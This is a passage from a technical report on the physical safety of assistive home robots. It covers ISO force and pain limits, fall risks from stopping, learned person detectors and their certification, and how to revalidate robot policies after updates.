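
The force limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz. According to Zanella and colleagues, researchers there pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they felt pain. Pain is a cautious limit if it always comes before injury. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) state this assumption in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, which reports their own tests on 90 Korean men.

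The assumption is reasonable for a factory worker but less safe for an older person whose skin tears easily, or who has lost feeling in the hands and would not notice a painful grip. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, a review of how developers test such robots, concludes that the limits do not apply to children, elderly people or patients. A robot that dresses someone touches them continuously, and the review adds that the limits concern only accidental contact and that researchers know little about what forces are acceptable in continuous contact with patients.

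The numbers are uncertain even for healthy adults. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, researchers tested 29 body parts on 40 men and found that pain began at average forces between 23.7 N and 106.9 N, depending on the body part. The highest average is below every limit in the table except the one for the face. This doesn't prove that the ISO limits are too high, because the shape and softness of the object affect the result. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial with 37 people, reports that findings differ considerably between studies for this reason. A manufacturer that copies 140 N from the specification therefore hasn't shown that the figure suits its own gripper.

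Shape matters most in feeding. Zanella and colleagues explain that the force limits typically assume a contact area of at most 1 cm². If the tips of a fork touch the face over a twentieth of that area, the same pressure corresponds to about 3 N instead of 65 N. The formula would then limit the fork to less than 1 cm/s, which is too slow for a meal, so a feeding robot needs a blunt or flexible utensil, or an arm that gives way at a very light touch.

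The published limits also rest on blunt impacts. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, tested sharp shapes by swinging metal edges at 1 to 2 m/s against pigs' feet, as a substitute for human hands. They counted 80 skin cuts when the edge struck at 70 degrees and 27 at a shallower 45 degrees, and concluded that glancing blows injure less than perpendicular ones. This is mildly reassuring for a gripper that brushes past a hand. But each test was a single blow, so the results don't show how a sleeve dragged slowly along an old person's forearm affects the skin.

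None of these limits accounts for balance, although a fall may be the worst outcome for the cup robot's user. Suppose a 60 kg person (about 590 N) is standing with their centre of mass 10 cm in front of their heels, and the arm pushes steadily backwards on their chest at a height of 1.2 m. They start to tip when the push exceeds about 49 N (590 N × 0.1 m ÷ 1.2 m). The chest limit of 140 N is nearly three times that. A steady adult would lean forward or step back, but someone with poor balance may not be able to do either.

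### When stopping makes things worse

A protective stop works well when the robot is moving towards someone, but it can be the wrong reaction when the person depends on the robot. A therapist interviewed for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) wanted people to be able to lean on a robot that accompanies them, and said it would then have to support them. If such a robot brakes suddenly while someone is walking and leaning on it, their feet stop late or their upper body keeps going, and they may fall over it.

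A robot that helps people stand up must be stronger than the cup robot, which could not lift anyone. Suppose it is supplying 200 N, about a third of a 60 kg person's weight, and has raised the person 25 cm from the seat when a sensor fails. If the robot freezes, the person is stuck in a half-crouch on legs too weak to stand up unaided. If it cuts the motor power and the arm goes limp, the person loses that support. If their legs then give way, they fall 25 cm in under a quarter of a second and, if they are still above the seat, hit it at about 2.2 m/s.

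Freezing is also dangerous when the arm isn't supporting any weight. A gripper that has trapped a hand against the armrest will keep pressing if it stops in place. A feeding arm that stops with the fork in someone's mouth leaves it there while they cough or turn their head. A two-legged robot such as NEO needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power could make the 30 kg robot fall onto the person beside it.

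ISO's definitions can accommodate these cases, because they don't require a robot to stand still in a safe state. However, the standard's account of physical assistance is rather optimistic. ISO notes that people can freely hold and release a robot that is not fastened to them, such as a powered walking aid, to control or stop the assistance. But someone with their full weight on the handles can't let go without falling, and a stop button would carry the same risk.

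### Lowering the person

In the standing-up example, the robot should lower the person back onto the seat, which takes two and a half seconds at 0.1 m/s. During that time the robot may have to support much more than 200 N, because the person's legs may stop bearing weight.

The controller must do far more to lower a person safely than to stop. An ordinary protective stop can often rely on brakes that close when the power fails. For controlled lowering, the motors or a mechanical damper must still work after the fault, with enough stored energy for the whole movement. The controller must also measure the load with a sensor other than the one that failed and check that the chair is still there. If someone has pushed the chair away, the robot should hold the person and call for help. Lowering then becomes a safety function, and the manufacturer has to determine a performance level for the whole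 chain of sensors, computer and motors.

A limit on energy doesn't replace this work. Some controllers have a virtual energy tank, a running budget for the energy the robot may put into its movements. Zanella and colleagues report that such a budget can also restrain a controller that learns by trial and error. But a chest that reaches the short-impact limit of 280 N has absorbed only F²/(2k) ≈ 1.6 J, whereas lifting someone by 25 cm with 200 N takes 50 J. A budget small enough to make every collision harmless would run out almost as soon as a lift began, and according to the review, part of the control may switch off when the tank is empty. For a robot that lifts people, limiting speed and power (the rate at which the robot delivers energy) makes more sense.

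### Yielding to the person

In other cases the robot should give way. The usual method is impedance control, in which motors and software make the arm behave like a spring with a damper. The further someone pushes it from its intended position, the harder it pushes back. If the spring is soft, a trapped hand comes free more easily, and a person can push away a fork the arm is holding. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes an arm with touch-sensitive skin. Researchers programmed the arm either to stop after contact or to move away.

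It is hard to choose how stiff the arm should be. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, an accidental bump that displaces the arm by 5 cm meets a force of only 25 N, but someone who leans on it with 200 N sinks 40 cm. With 5,000 N/m, they sink only 4 cm, which is good support, but a bump that displaces the arm by the same 5 cm meets 250 N. No single stiffness suits both cases, so the controller has to recognise whether the person is pushing the arm away or holding on to it. The direction of the force is only a partial clue, because someone who is falling grabs in any direction.

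The arm can also jump if the person suddenly lets go. At 5,000 N/m, the virtual spring stores 4 J under that 200 N load. Without damping, this energy would send an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg upward at almost 1.3 m/s, well above the 0.84 m/s calculated for the chest. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) points out that the specification's speed limit comes with no formal analysis of stability during contact, or when the robot switches between contact and free movement.

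Yielding is also too slow to soften the initial impact. In the collision model, the force peaks after (π/2)√(μ/k) seconds, which is 21 milliseconds for the chest and about 4 for the hand. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second may not have delivered a new one by then. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose an impedance controller that makes the arm behave as if it were lighter, so that it may move faster under the same force limit, and report higher permitted speeds for two robot arms. A manufacturer would have to show that the motors react within those few milliseconds, because otherwise the arm would still hit the person with its real mass. A light arm with soft padding needs no reaction time, which is a good reason for ISO's practice of putting inherently safe design first.

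Studies of learned policies have so far tested whether robots can complete such tasks more than whether they can do so safely with frail people. *Dressing in Motion* tested its robot on seated people who did not rely on it for balance, and the success rate doesn't measure how hard the robot pulled. Römer and colleagues ran their feeding trials on a printed face, which could not cough or bite. Braking along the planned path is sensible when the robot is beside a person, but questionable when it is inside a mouth.

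### Does safety lie in the robot or in the relationship?

The more a robot touches people, the more its safety depends on what they do. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that the robot changes what the person does, and the person changes what the robot perceives and does next. Lee therefore treats safety as a property of the robot and the person together.

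Lee argues that narrowing the operating envelope is not a solution, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home. A robot that is safe only with healthy adults in standard rooms would hardly be a domestic robot. Lee also says that choosing the limits is partly a value judgement, and asks "Whose gait sets the baseline?" Older people are often the main intended users, but Lee says the groups that write the standard do not systematically include them.

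The pain studies support this last point. One tested 40 men, another tested 90 Korean men, and the main source of the ISO limits tested healthy adults. ISO was aware of the problem in 2014. In a footnote to its reference to ISO 13855, which covers how fast people approach machines, it requires manufacturers to consider whether the data suit the robot's users, especially elderly people and children, but leaves them to find better data.

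Lee also says that ISO 13482 has no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from the relationship between person and robot. That criticism is fair for those hazards but would be wrong for the whole standard, because the 2024 draft contains binding performance requirements for safety functions.

There is still a good case for fixed physical limits. Two laboratories can press the same gripper against the same force sensor and get nearly the same result before anyone buys the robot. Like a distance limit, a contact limit holds whatever the learned policy does. It also protects people whose behaviour nobody predicted, because a collision at 0.1 m/s is gentle whether the person was standing still or reaching for the cup at the wrong moment. Lee wants engineers to ask whether the robot's engagement remains safe across the full range of human states. That question is useful but has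 no pass mark yet, and a manufacturer under pressure to sell could answer it with a few reassuring user trials.

Still, fixed limits can fail to prevent harm that the robot and its user cause together. Suppose the cup robot approaches so cautiously that its user gets impatient, leans out of the armchair to take the cup and falls. The robot hasn't touched anyone or exceeded any limit. Only trials with people like the intended users would reveal this problem, and ISO's definition of validation already covers such trials. The manufacturer could measure how far people reach and how long they wait, then set a maximum for each.

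The right force limit also depends on the person's state at the time. A steady push of 60 N on the chest is well below the specification's limit and probably harmless to someone sitting back in an armchair, but by the calculation above it could tip the same person over when they are standing. The manufacturer could set one limit for seated people and a lower one for standing people. The robot must reliably detect that the person is sitting to use the higher limit. If it can't, the lower limit must always apply.

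## Can a learned component carry a safety function itself?

A safety cage calculates its limits from the distance between the robot and the nearest person. Motion capture can supply that distance in a laboratory, but in a living room the cup robot has to tell a person from a coat on a chair and notice someone lying behind the sofa.

To be useful, the robot must come close to furniture but keep its distance from people. If it treated every object as a person, it would have to stay 0.5 m from the table where the cup is. Some part of the robot therefore has to tell people and furniture apart, and in a cluttered home that part will usually be a neural network trained on images.

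If the network classifies a child under a blanket on the sofa as a cushion, the cage lifts its distance limit and the arm may hit the child, even though the cage has worked as designed. The network is therefore part of the safety function, at usage level A1 of ISO/IEC TR 5469.

### What class II calls for

Under the scheme in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the manufacturer has to argue that an image-recognition network belongs to class II, which needs methods beyond the existing functional safety standards. ISO 13849-1 can cover the camera's wiring, the processor and the ordinary code around the network, but it gives no method for showing that the network recognises a person under a blanket. The manufacturer would have to list the properties the network needs, choose methods for achieving each one, and justify the claim that these methods together reduce the risk enough.

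TR 5469 gives no criterion for accepting this justification. If the methods are not convincing, the network is in class III, so a person detector's class depends largely on how well the available methods work.

### Monitors for unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether a new image resembles the training data. If the image doesn't, the monitor puts the robot in a safe state, because nobody has tested the detector on such images. Some monitors compare the image with the training data, and others look for unusual activity inside the network. Engineers can also train a second, simpler network to predict when the detector's answer is reliable, but they have to show that the two networks are independent enough.

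The monitor flags unfamiliar images, which are not always the ones the detector gets wrong. A new lampshade can make the whole room look different without hiding anyone. A hand sticking out from behind a familiar sofa changes only a few pixels, so the monitor may not react when the detector misses it. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, tiny, seemingly random changes to an image can also cause a deep network to misclassify it, which makes it hard to check inputs reliably.

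False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. A robot that works two hours a day and takes ten images a second processes 72,000 images a day. If the monitor wrongly rejects one in 1,000, the robot could stop 72 times a day. The manufacturer could require five rejected images in a row before the robot stops, but that adds 0.4 seconds to the reaction time. Under the speed and separation formula, this delay would reduce the permitted speed at 1.3 m from 0.61 m/s to zero.

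### How sure is the detector?

A detector usually outputs a score with each answer, such as 0.99 for "nobody here", and the robot could slow down whenever the score is low. Engineers can improve on the raw score by measuring how much the answers vary across several trained networks, or across repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off.

Such a score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 0.99 are right 99% of the time. Even a calibrated score can be much too high for some kinds of image. Suppose the detector gives 10,000 images a score of 0.99 for "nobody here" and is wrong about 100 of them, which is perfect calibration. If 500 of the images show dim rooms and 80 of the errors are among those, the detector is wrong in 16% of the dim images and 0.2% of the others. The manufacturer can check calibration separately for dim rooms, but only after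 identifying dim light as a problem.

### Two detectors with the same blind spot

Safety engineers often guard against a failing component by adding a second one. If each of two detectors misses one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. But if the second detector misses a tenth of the people the first misses, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often.

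Learned detectors are likely to share errors, because their developers often use similar images and methods. According to Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, AI person detectors can perform worse or fail when a person is partly hidden or in an unusual posture. Both can be true of an older person who has fallen behind a table, and a second camera network may do no better than the first.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for example by using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. Different sensors probably help most, because ultrasound works in the dark, when a camera doesn't. But a thick blanket may hide a person's outline from the camera and also absorb much of the sound, so the manufacturer has to measure how often both sensors miss the same person rather than just multiply their separate miss rates.

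It is safer for the robot to stop whenever either detector finds a person, but it will then also stop for false alarms from both. Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, but the robot would fail to stop if either one missed a person.

### Statistical bounds on missed people

The rate calculations for frozen policies also apply to a detector, with approaches to a person in place of hours. Suppose the robot approaches someone once per hour of operation, and the manufacturer wants fewer than one missed person per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d. The manufacturer then needs about three million independent approaches without a miss. At one staged approach a minute, day and night, the test would take almost six years.

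Random testing is especially weak for rare situations. If one approach in 1,000 involves a person on the floor, 10,000 random approaches include only about ten such cases. Even if the detector finds all ten people, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for people on the floor is 26%.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests including rare but serious events more often, in proportion to their risk. If the manufacturer stages 3,000 approaches to people on the floor, which is a feasible number, and the detector finds everyone, the upper bound on its miss rate for such people falls to 0.1%. These cases make up only a thousandth of all approaches, so they would add at most one miss per million approaches.

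However, the tests have to be independent and realistic. Three thousand frames from one video of one actor count as little more than a single test, and an actor lying neatly on a rug may look very different from someone who has fallen between a bed and a wall.

### Arguing that the evidence is enough

No single method is sufficient, so the manufacturer needs an assurance case, a structured argument that the combined evidence shows the detector is acceptably safe for its stated use. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for building one, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements for the learned component, the data, training, verification and deployment.

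For the cup robot, the argument might start with the claim that the robot never drives into a person at a harmful speed. The manufacturer turns this into a requirement for the detector, such as finding anyone within 3 m in 0.15 seconds, with a maximum miss rate. At the data stage, the manufacturer must provide evidence that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Verification uses data kept out of training, and tests at the deployment stage show whether the detector still meets its requirement with the robot's real camera and processor.

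This order helps a reviewer find weak points. If the manufacturer claims that the data cover all ordinary homes, the reviewer can ask how many pictures show people on the floor. But AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements from an earlier hazard analysis and does not set an acceptable miss rate. If that analysis left out people on the floor, the robot could still run over somebody's hand even though the argument was complete on paper.

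Good documentation does not guarantee good evidence, as a small example shows. In *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, two students, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), built a camera system to recognise who may enter a dangerous factory area. They wrote an assurance argument and drew on ISO 8800, a standard on AI in road vehicles. Their best version reached 97% accuracy, but only with a limited set of people in an unchanging setting. That figure also does not measure safety, because it counts harmless refusals as errors along with dangerous admissions. The students concluded that such systems need better data, wider testing and adapted standards.

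### When the safety envelope is learned too

A network can also calculate the safety envelope. For an arm with several joints, engineers generally can't compute the exact safe set (the states from which the arm can still avoid a collision). Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, trained a network to approximate it. The network takes the joint positions and the direction of movement, and estimates the highest joint speed from which the arm can still stop without hitting anything.

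The researchers generated the training data by solving many optimisation problems. For four moving joints, they produced 600,000 examples in about 10 hours on 32 processor cores. For five joints, they produced 1.2 million in about 72 hours. To allow for the network's errors, they subtract a margin from its output. With a margin of 30%, an estimate of 1 radian per second becomes a limit of 0.7.

The usual proof of safety requires every state in the set to have a command that keeps the robot in the set. A learned set rarely meets this condition everywhere. The four-joint set failed it at 0.91% of 100,000 states tested near the boundary. The researchers therefore proved their results for weaker conditions, which let the arm leave the set for a few time steps if it can return. The weakest condition failed at 0.02% of states for four joints and 0.071% for five. These figures are percentages of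 sampled states, not accident rates.

If the learned set meets the required condition, the controller can always find another safe plan. If the set doesn't meet it and the controller can't find a plan, the arm follows the rest of its last safe plan and then makes a stopping movement. This backup is guaranteed to work only if the learned set lies entirely inside the true one and the computer finishes planning the stopping movement in time. Both guarantees also assume an accurate model of the arm and stationary obstacles. Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee in practice that the learned set meets these conditions. They also correct their 2024 proof, which relied on too weak a condition.

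In 400 simulated reaching movements, a controller with no safe set failed almost 70% of the time when it planned 15 steps ahead. The best controller using the learned set failed less than 2% of the time when it planned 45 steps ahead with a margin above 30%. A much simpler controller with no learned part, which required every plan to end at a standstill, never failed on this task, but its greater caution reduced performance. On a measure combining distance from the target and effort, it did over 30% worse than the best possible movement, compared with about 15% to 18% worse for the controllers with the learned set.

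The researchers then ran one of their controllers on a real six-joint arm, the Unitree Z1. The arm's tip followed a box in a person's hand while the arm stayed clear of fixed obstacles. This is weak evidence about safety near people, because the person's body was not among the obstacles the controller had to avoid. The controller aimed for a 15 cm gap between the tip and the box but was not required to keep it. Because of joint friction, it also planned from its own predictions instead of measured joint positions. Only 92% of control cycles finished within the 10 milliseconds allowed.

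A learned safe set would bring little benefit for the cup robot's base, since a one-line formula gives the base's stopping distance. A learned set is more attractive for a complicated arm, but the manufacturer would still need a conventional backup for the cases the network gets wrong.

### What standards and certificates cover so far

The unfinished ISO/IEC TS 22440 series should help manufacturers more than TR 5469 does. According to DIN, part 1 will also include requirements for AI inside a safety function, for manufacturers to use with existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes part 2 as guidance on methods and architectures, with details on machine learning and how security threats can affect safety. Experts in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together.

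According to ISO/IEC, part 3, which was still a committee draft in April 2026, will contain application examples. The published scopes of parts 1 and 2 do not set an acceptable miss rate or mention robots in homes.

The clearest example of a certified learned person detector is NeuraSafe, a factory camera from the Czech company Invanta. In April 2025, Invanta announced that the camera had achieved safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest of four grades in the functional safety standard EN 61508. According to Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), it can stop a machine within milliseconds when someone enters a dangerous zone. The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník reports that TÜV issued the certificate and calls it a world first.

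Invanta gives no performance level, but the failure rates for SIL 1 correspond to levels b and c in ISO 13849-1. If the cup robot's risk assessment requires level d, SIL 1 is too low. The company recommends NeuraSafe for machines, robot workstations and production lines. Monitoring a defined zone in a factory with a camera is easier than monitoring from a robot that moves around a home, and the certificate is not evidence that the detector would work in a home.

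Other announcements need careful reading. NVIDIA's *Build functional safety AI agents for industrial robots* reports that TÜV Rheinland "successfully inspected" a safety concept in which fixed cameras watch for people around an autonomous forklift. This is a useful early step, but it does not certify a finished detector to a performance level. LUIS's *The world's first safe AI camera* advertises a vehicle camera that warns the driver about people. LUIS calls the camera's communication with the vehicle "functionally safe", which does not establish how reliably the camera's AI detects a person.

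Sensors without a learned safety channel have reached higher grades. All About Industries reports that Sonair's ADAR, a 3D ultrasonic sensor, achieved SIL 2 and performance level d, with fewer than 0.15 dangerous failures per million hours. A second 3D system, the SR-1 for fenceless robot cells, also reached level d, according to Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System*. It is unclear whether the SR-1 uses machine learning, so it can't be cited as a certified learned detector.

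### Should learning stay out of safety functions altogether?

Some safety specialists think no learned part should ever decide whether a robot stops. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* argues that nobody fully understands how an AI safety system will behave in every situation, so it has no true fail-safe. Engineers can design an ordinary sensor to stop the robot when a wire breaks, but a neural network can miss a person without any part failing, so the robot keeps moving.

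In Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, Sonair similarly advises keeping the certified, deterministic safety channel independent of the AI. The company sells a certified safety sensor and has an interest in this answer, but the engineering argument is good. An engineer can map the area that a laser scanner covers and add another sensor where there is a gap, but there is no equivalent way to identify all the images in which a network will miss a person.

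Defenders of learned detection can reply that conventional sensors also miss people, especially in homes. A typical laser scanner measures in a single horizontal plane. If that plane is 20 cm above the floor, it passes over the outstretched arm of someone lying down and under the head of someone leaning out of an armchair. Neither miss would affect the scanner's performance level.

Standards writers already treat detection as a separate problem. IEC 62998-1 covers sensors that protect people, with special emphasis on how dependably a sensor detects people and how its surroundings affect it. According to a note in BSI's preview, sensors in public places may also have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. Many people who would want a cup robot use a walking stick or a wheelchair.

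One of EHS Today's own examples supports the reply. In 2018, a warehouse robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, but its safety system did not account for what it was carrying. The article recommends assessing the risks at each site before installing a robot. A manufacturer of home robots can hardly assess every customer's home, or reassess it whenever someone brings in a new hazard, such as an aerosol can.

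A learned safety function is hardest to justify where the robot only needs to detect that something is in its way. A 3D sensor with a conventional safety channel can do this, and a learned detector can add earlier warnings without being able to cancel a stop. This arrangement doesn't address the pills left near a child, so a strict ban on learned safety functions is too broad for a robot that handles many different objects.

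The manufacturer can also make a missed detection less harmful by limiting the arm's speed near people to 0.16 m/s, the sustained-contact limit calculated earlier for the face. A healthy, seated adult whom the detector missed would then probably feel only a push, so a lower performance level might be enough. Someone standing with poor balance could still fall, so the manufacturer would have to justify the lower level separately for that person.

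## When must a robot be validated again after an update?

The evidence that a policy or a person detector is safe enough applies to the version the manufacturer tested. An update replaces that version, and the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, at least up to clause 4.3, gives no procedure for deciding which tests to repeat.

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a safety claim can lapse after changes such as retraining a model, updating firmware, recalibrating a sensor or giving the robot new tasks or users, even if nothing has visibly failed. The paper recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to the robot's body or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. This advice is sensible, but it is hard to tell whether retraining a neural network is a minor change.

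### Why retraining defeats impact analysis

Change-impact analysis traces which parts of a system a change can affect. Suppose an engineer raises the grip force of a programmed cup robot from 5 to 8 newtons. The engineer searches the code and finds that lifting and handover use this number but navigation does not. The engineer then retests lifting and handover and keeps the old evidence for navigation.

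In a learned policy, the same parameters contribute to many different movements. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) retrained π0.5, a model with about 2.7 billion parameters, and let all of them change. An engineer could not tell from comparing the parameters before and after training whether, for example, the robot now lets go of cups too early.

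An update that trains only a small number of parameters can still make a robot worse at tasks it had already learned. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (Garg, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. After a simulated robot learned two new stacking tasks this way, its average success rate on ten earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 28.0%.

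Impact analysis still works for the software around the policy. For example, many policies output numbers on a fixed scale, which the robot converts into physical movements using ranges taken from the training data. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that new ranges can invalidate a safety limit expressed on the old scale. If an output of 1.0 meant 0.5 m/s before the update and 1 m/s afterwards, a limit of 0.6 would allow 0.6 m/s instead of 0.3. An engineer can find this dependency in the code, or avoid it by setting the limit in metres per second.

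### Regressions on real robots

A regression is a behaviour that gets worse after an update. Garg and colleagues measured one on ALOHA, a two-armed research robot. Before retraining, the π0.5 model usually reached for the right object but never managed to grip it. They retrained it on 30 demonstrations of picking up cubes, just over two minutes of recordings, and it learned to do this. But when asked to put an object into a container, it no longer moved towards the container after trying to grip the object. It had never completed this task before, so it lost part of a movement rather than a finished skill.

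| Training | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up cubes (Garg and colleagues, real robot) | Success with cubes rose from 0% to 65% | Moves towards the container fell from 25% to 0% |
| Two stacking tasks (Garg and colleagues, simulation) | Success at stacking reached 93% | Average success on ten earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6% |
| Five tasks in sequence (Zhu and colleagues, real robot) | The last task, pushing a box, scored 85 out of 100 | Hanging up a cup scored 0, compared with 97.5 for a model trained only on that task |

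Another result from ALOHA matters more for safety. After training on a single green cube, the robot reached for the right unfamiliar object in 40% of trials, down from 70%. Its success rate with such objects still rose from 0% to 25%, because it could now grip them. A manufacturer who measured only the success rate would see an improvement, but a home robot with the same change might pick up the wrong medicine bottle more often.

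The losses in the table are extreme because the researchers trained only on the new tasks. When Zhu and colleagues mixed in old demonstrations, the average score over the five tasks was 97.2, compared with 31.4 without them. A manufacturer that has kept its old demonstrations can do the same and should not release an update that wipes out old skills.

Old recordings can preserve only the behaviour they contain. Garg and colleagues also trained a policy on human demonstrations of picking up and placing objects, but not of pushing them. When asked to push a container, the robot picked it up instead in 43% of the runs that viewers rated. New recordings from customers' homes could add to this problem if, for example, a thousand ordinary handovers outweigh the few in which the user nearly fell. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that repeated observations of common cases can steer a model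 away from rarer ones that also matter.

An update can also introduce new failures even when the average success rate improves. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a case that an old classifier got right and its replacement gets wrong. Suppose the old cup policy completes 9,900 of 10,000 test handovers and the new one completes 9,920. The new policy may have fixed 70 failures and introduced 50 others. If most of the 50 involve people with a weak grip, the update is worse for them.

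Research on classifiers suggests that such flips are hard to avoid. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate of negative flips even after retraining on old and new data together. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), these flips are most likely when a model learns new categories. A person detector that learns to recognise dogs might therefore start to miss crawling children, and its manufacturer would have to test for that.

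### What it costs to notice a regression

Suppose the old policy completes 99% of handovers and the new one 98%, so that failures have doubled. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of trials needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the versions are equally good, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The square is about 7.85 and the expression in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295, so n = 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. At two minutes per handover, testing one version on one robot takes about 77 hours.

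| Fall in success rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 99% to 98% | 2,300 |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | 23,500 |
| 99.99% to 99.98% | 235,000 |

A more reliable robot therefore takes more testing to check. The test would still miss one in five regressions of the size it was designed to find.

Small losses can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate falls from 99% to 98%, yet 2,300 trials are too few to detect any single drop. The manufacturer should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally validated.

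Testing the old and new policies from the same starting conditions can reduce the number of tests needed, because only pairs with different outcomes show which policy fails more often. If the new policy fails wherever the old one did and in another 1% of cases, about 800 pairs are enough to detect the increase. If the two policies' failures are unrelated, pairing saves almost nothing. Exact pairing is possible in a simulator but not in tests with people, because a person can't hold out a hand in exactly the same way twice.

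### Repeating all the tests or a fixed set

Full revalidation is the simplest answer because the manufacturer doesn't have to guess what the update affected. The manufacturer reviews the hazards again and repeats every test and user trial. If 20 behaviours each need 2,300 two-minute trials, the total is 46,000 trials, or about 1,530 hours. Ten robots working day and night would finish in under a week, which a large company could afford.

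Trials with older people are harder to repeat. If each participant takes the cup 20 times, 2,300 handovers require 115 participants. A company that releases updates weekly, such as Weave, could hardly recruit that many people every week. Full revalidation is realistic for a major release once or twice a year.

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that the manufacturer runs on every version. For the cup robot, it would include the situations from the hazard analysis and every failure reported from a home. Engineers investigate each test that the old version passed and the new one fails. The suite needs fewer trials than random testing because it concentrates on dangerous situations.

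Even an unchanged policy can fail a test suite by chance. If the suite has 200 independent tests and the policy passes each one 99% of the time, it will fail at least one test in 87% of runs. Engineers therefore have to repeat the tests that matter most and decide in advance how many failures they will accept.

A fixed test suite also becomes less informative as developers train policies to pass it, so the manufacturer can keep some tests secret from them and search for new failures. *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a release check for robot policies that concentrates its tests near the boundary between success and failure. For the cup robot, this could mean testing many cup positions at the limit of the arm's reach, where a slightly different policy might drop the cup.

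### Trying the new policy in homes

A manufacturer can first run a new policy in the background while the old one controls the robot, as Sha and colleagues proposed for factory software. A thousand robots, each making ten handovers a day, would provide 10,000 comparisons daily without exposing anyone to the new policy's movements. Engineers can see whether the new policy would have driven faster or released the cup earlier than the old one.

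Comparing the two policies' commands while the old one controls the robot doesn't show what would have happened under the new one. If the new policy commands the arm to go left and the old one moves it right, the next image shows the arm on the right, and from then on the new policy is responding to a situation it would not have created. This method is good at finding disagreements between versions, but not at showing which would have spilled the water.

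In a staged release, the new policy controls a few robots first. Gao and colleagues recommend beginning high-risk tasks in simulation or a restricted workspace, gradually widening the robot's scope, and keeping earlier versions so they can be reinstalled.

Suppose 100 homes use the new cup policy for a week, with ten handovers a day. That gives 7,000 handovers, enough to notice a fall in the success rate from 99% to 98%. But customers would experience about 140 failed handovers instead of 70. A rise in injuries from one to ten per million handovers would almost certainly go unnoticed, because even at the higher rate the expected number of injuries in the trial is 0.07. Staged release limits how many people a bad update can harm, but a week without injuries is very weak evidence that serious accidents are still rare.

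Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of trial in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*. In their system, Robo-COP, a language model directs a robot arm and triggers retraining of its policy on the robot's own successful actions. The system tries the new policy first on the skills it was meant to improve, and if it fails, the old policy or a programmed movement takes over. At the end of the trial period, Robo-COP keeps the new policy only if a language model confirms that the target skills work, and neither overall success nor success on previously adopted skills has fallen by more than a set tolerance.

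Robo-COP rejected 5 of the 12 new policies it produced in simulation. Across ten simulated tasks, it succeeded in 73.8% of final tests, compared with 64.8% for a version that never changed the policy and 65.8% for one that retrained on a fixed schedule and installed every new policy. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing when to train and checking each new policy.

The check was not perfect. On three tasks that the original policy could do alone, Robo-COP succeeded in 80.0% of tests, while the version that never changed its policy succeeded in 89.3%. The two systems had also stored different notes from experience, which may explain part of the difference. On a real arm, one update the researchers installed without the check succeeded in 4 of 20 tests, compared with 8 of 20 for the old policy, but two equally good policies could easily differ that much by chance. The trial period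 on the real arm was only ten attempts, which is enough to reveal a collapse but not a fall from 99% to 98%. The researchers measured success at handling objects, not safety around people.

Robo-COP also shows that reinstalling the old policy may not restore the robot's earlier behaviour. After a rejected trial, the system's memory still contained advice based on the new policy's failures, so Robo-COP marks such advice as unverified. Hardware changes can cause the same problem. As *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes, a software rollback will not restore the behaviour that the manufacturer tested if a technician has replaced the gripper since the last version.

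### Keeping the evidence that still applies

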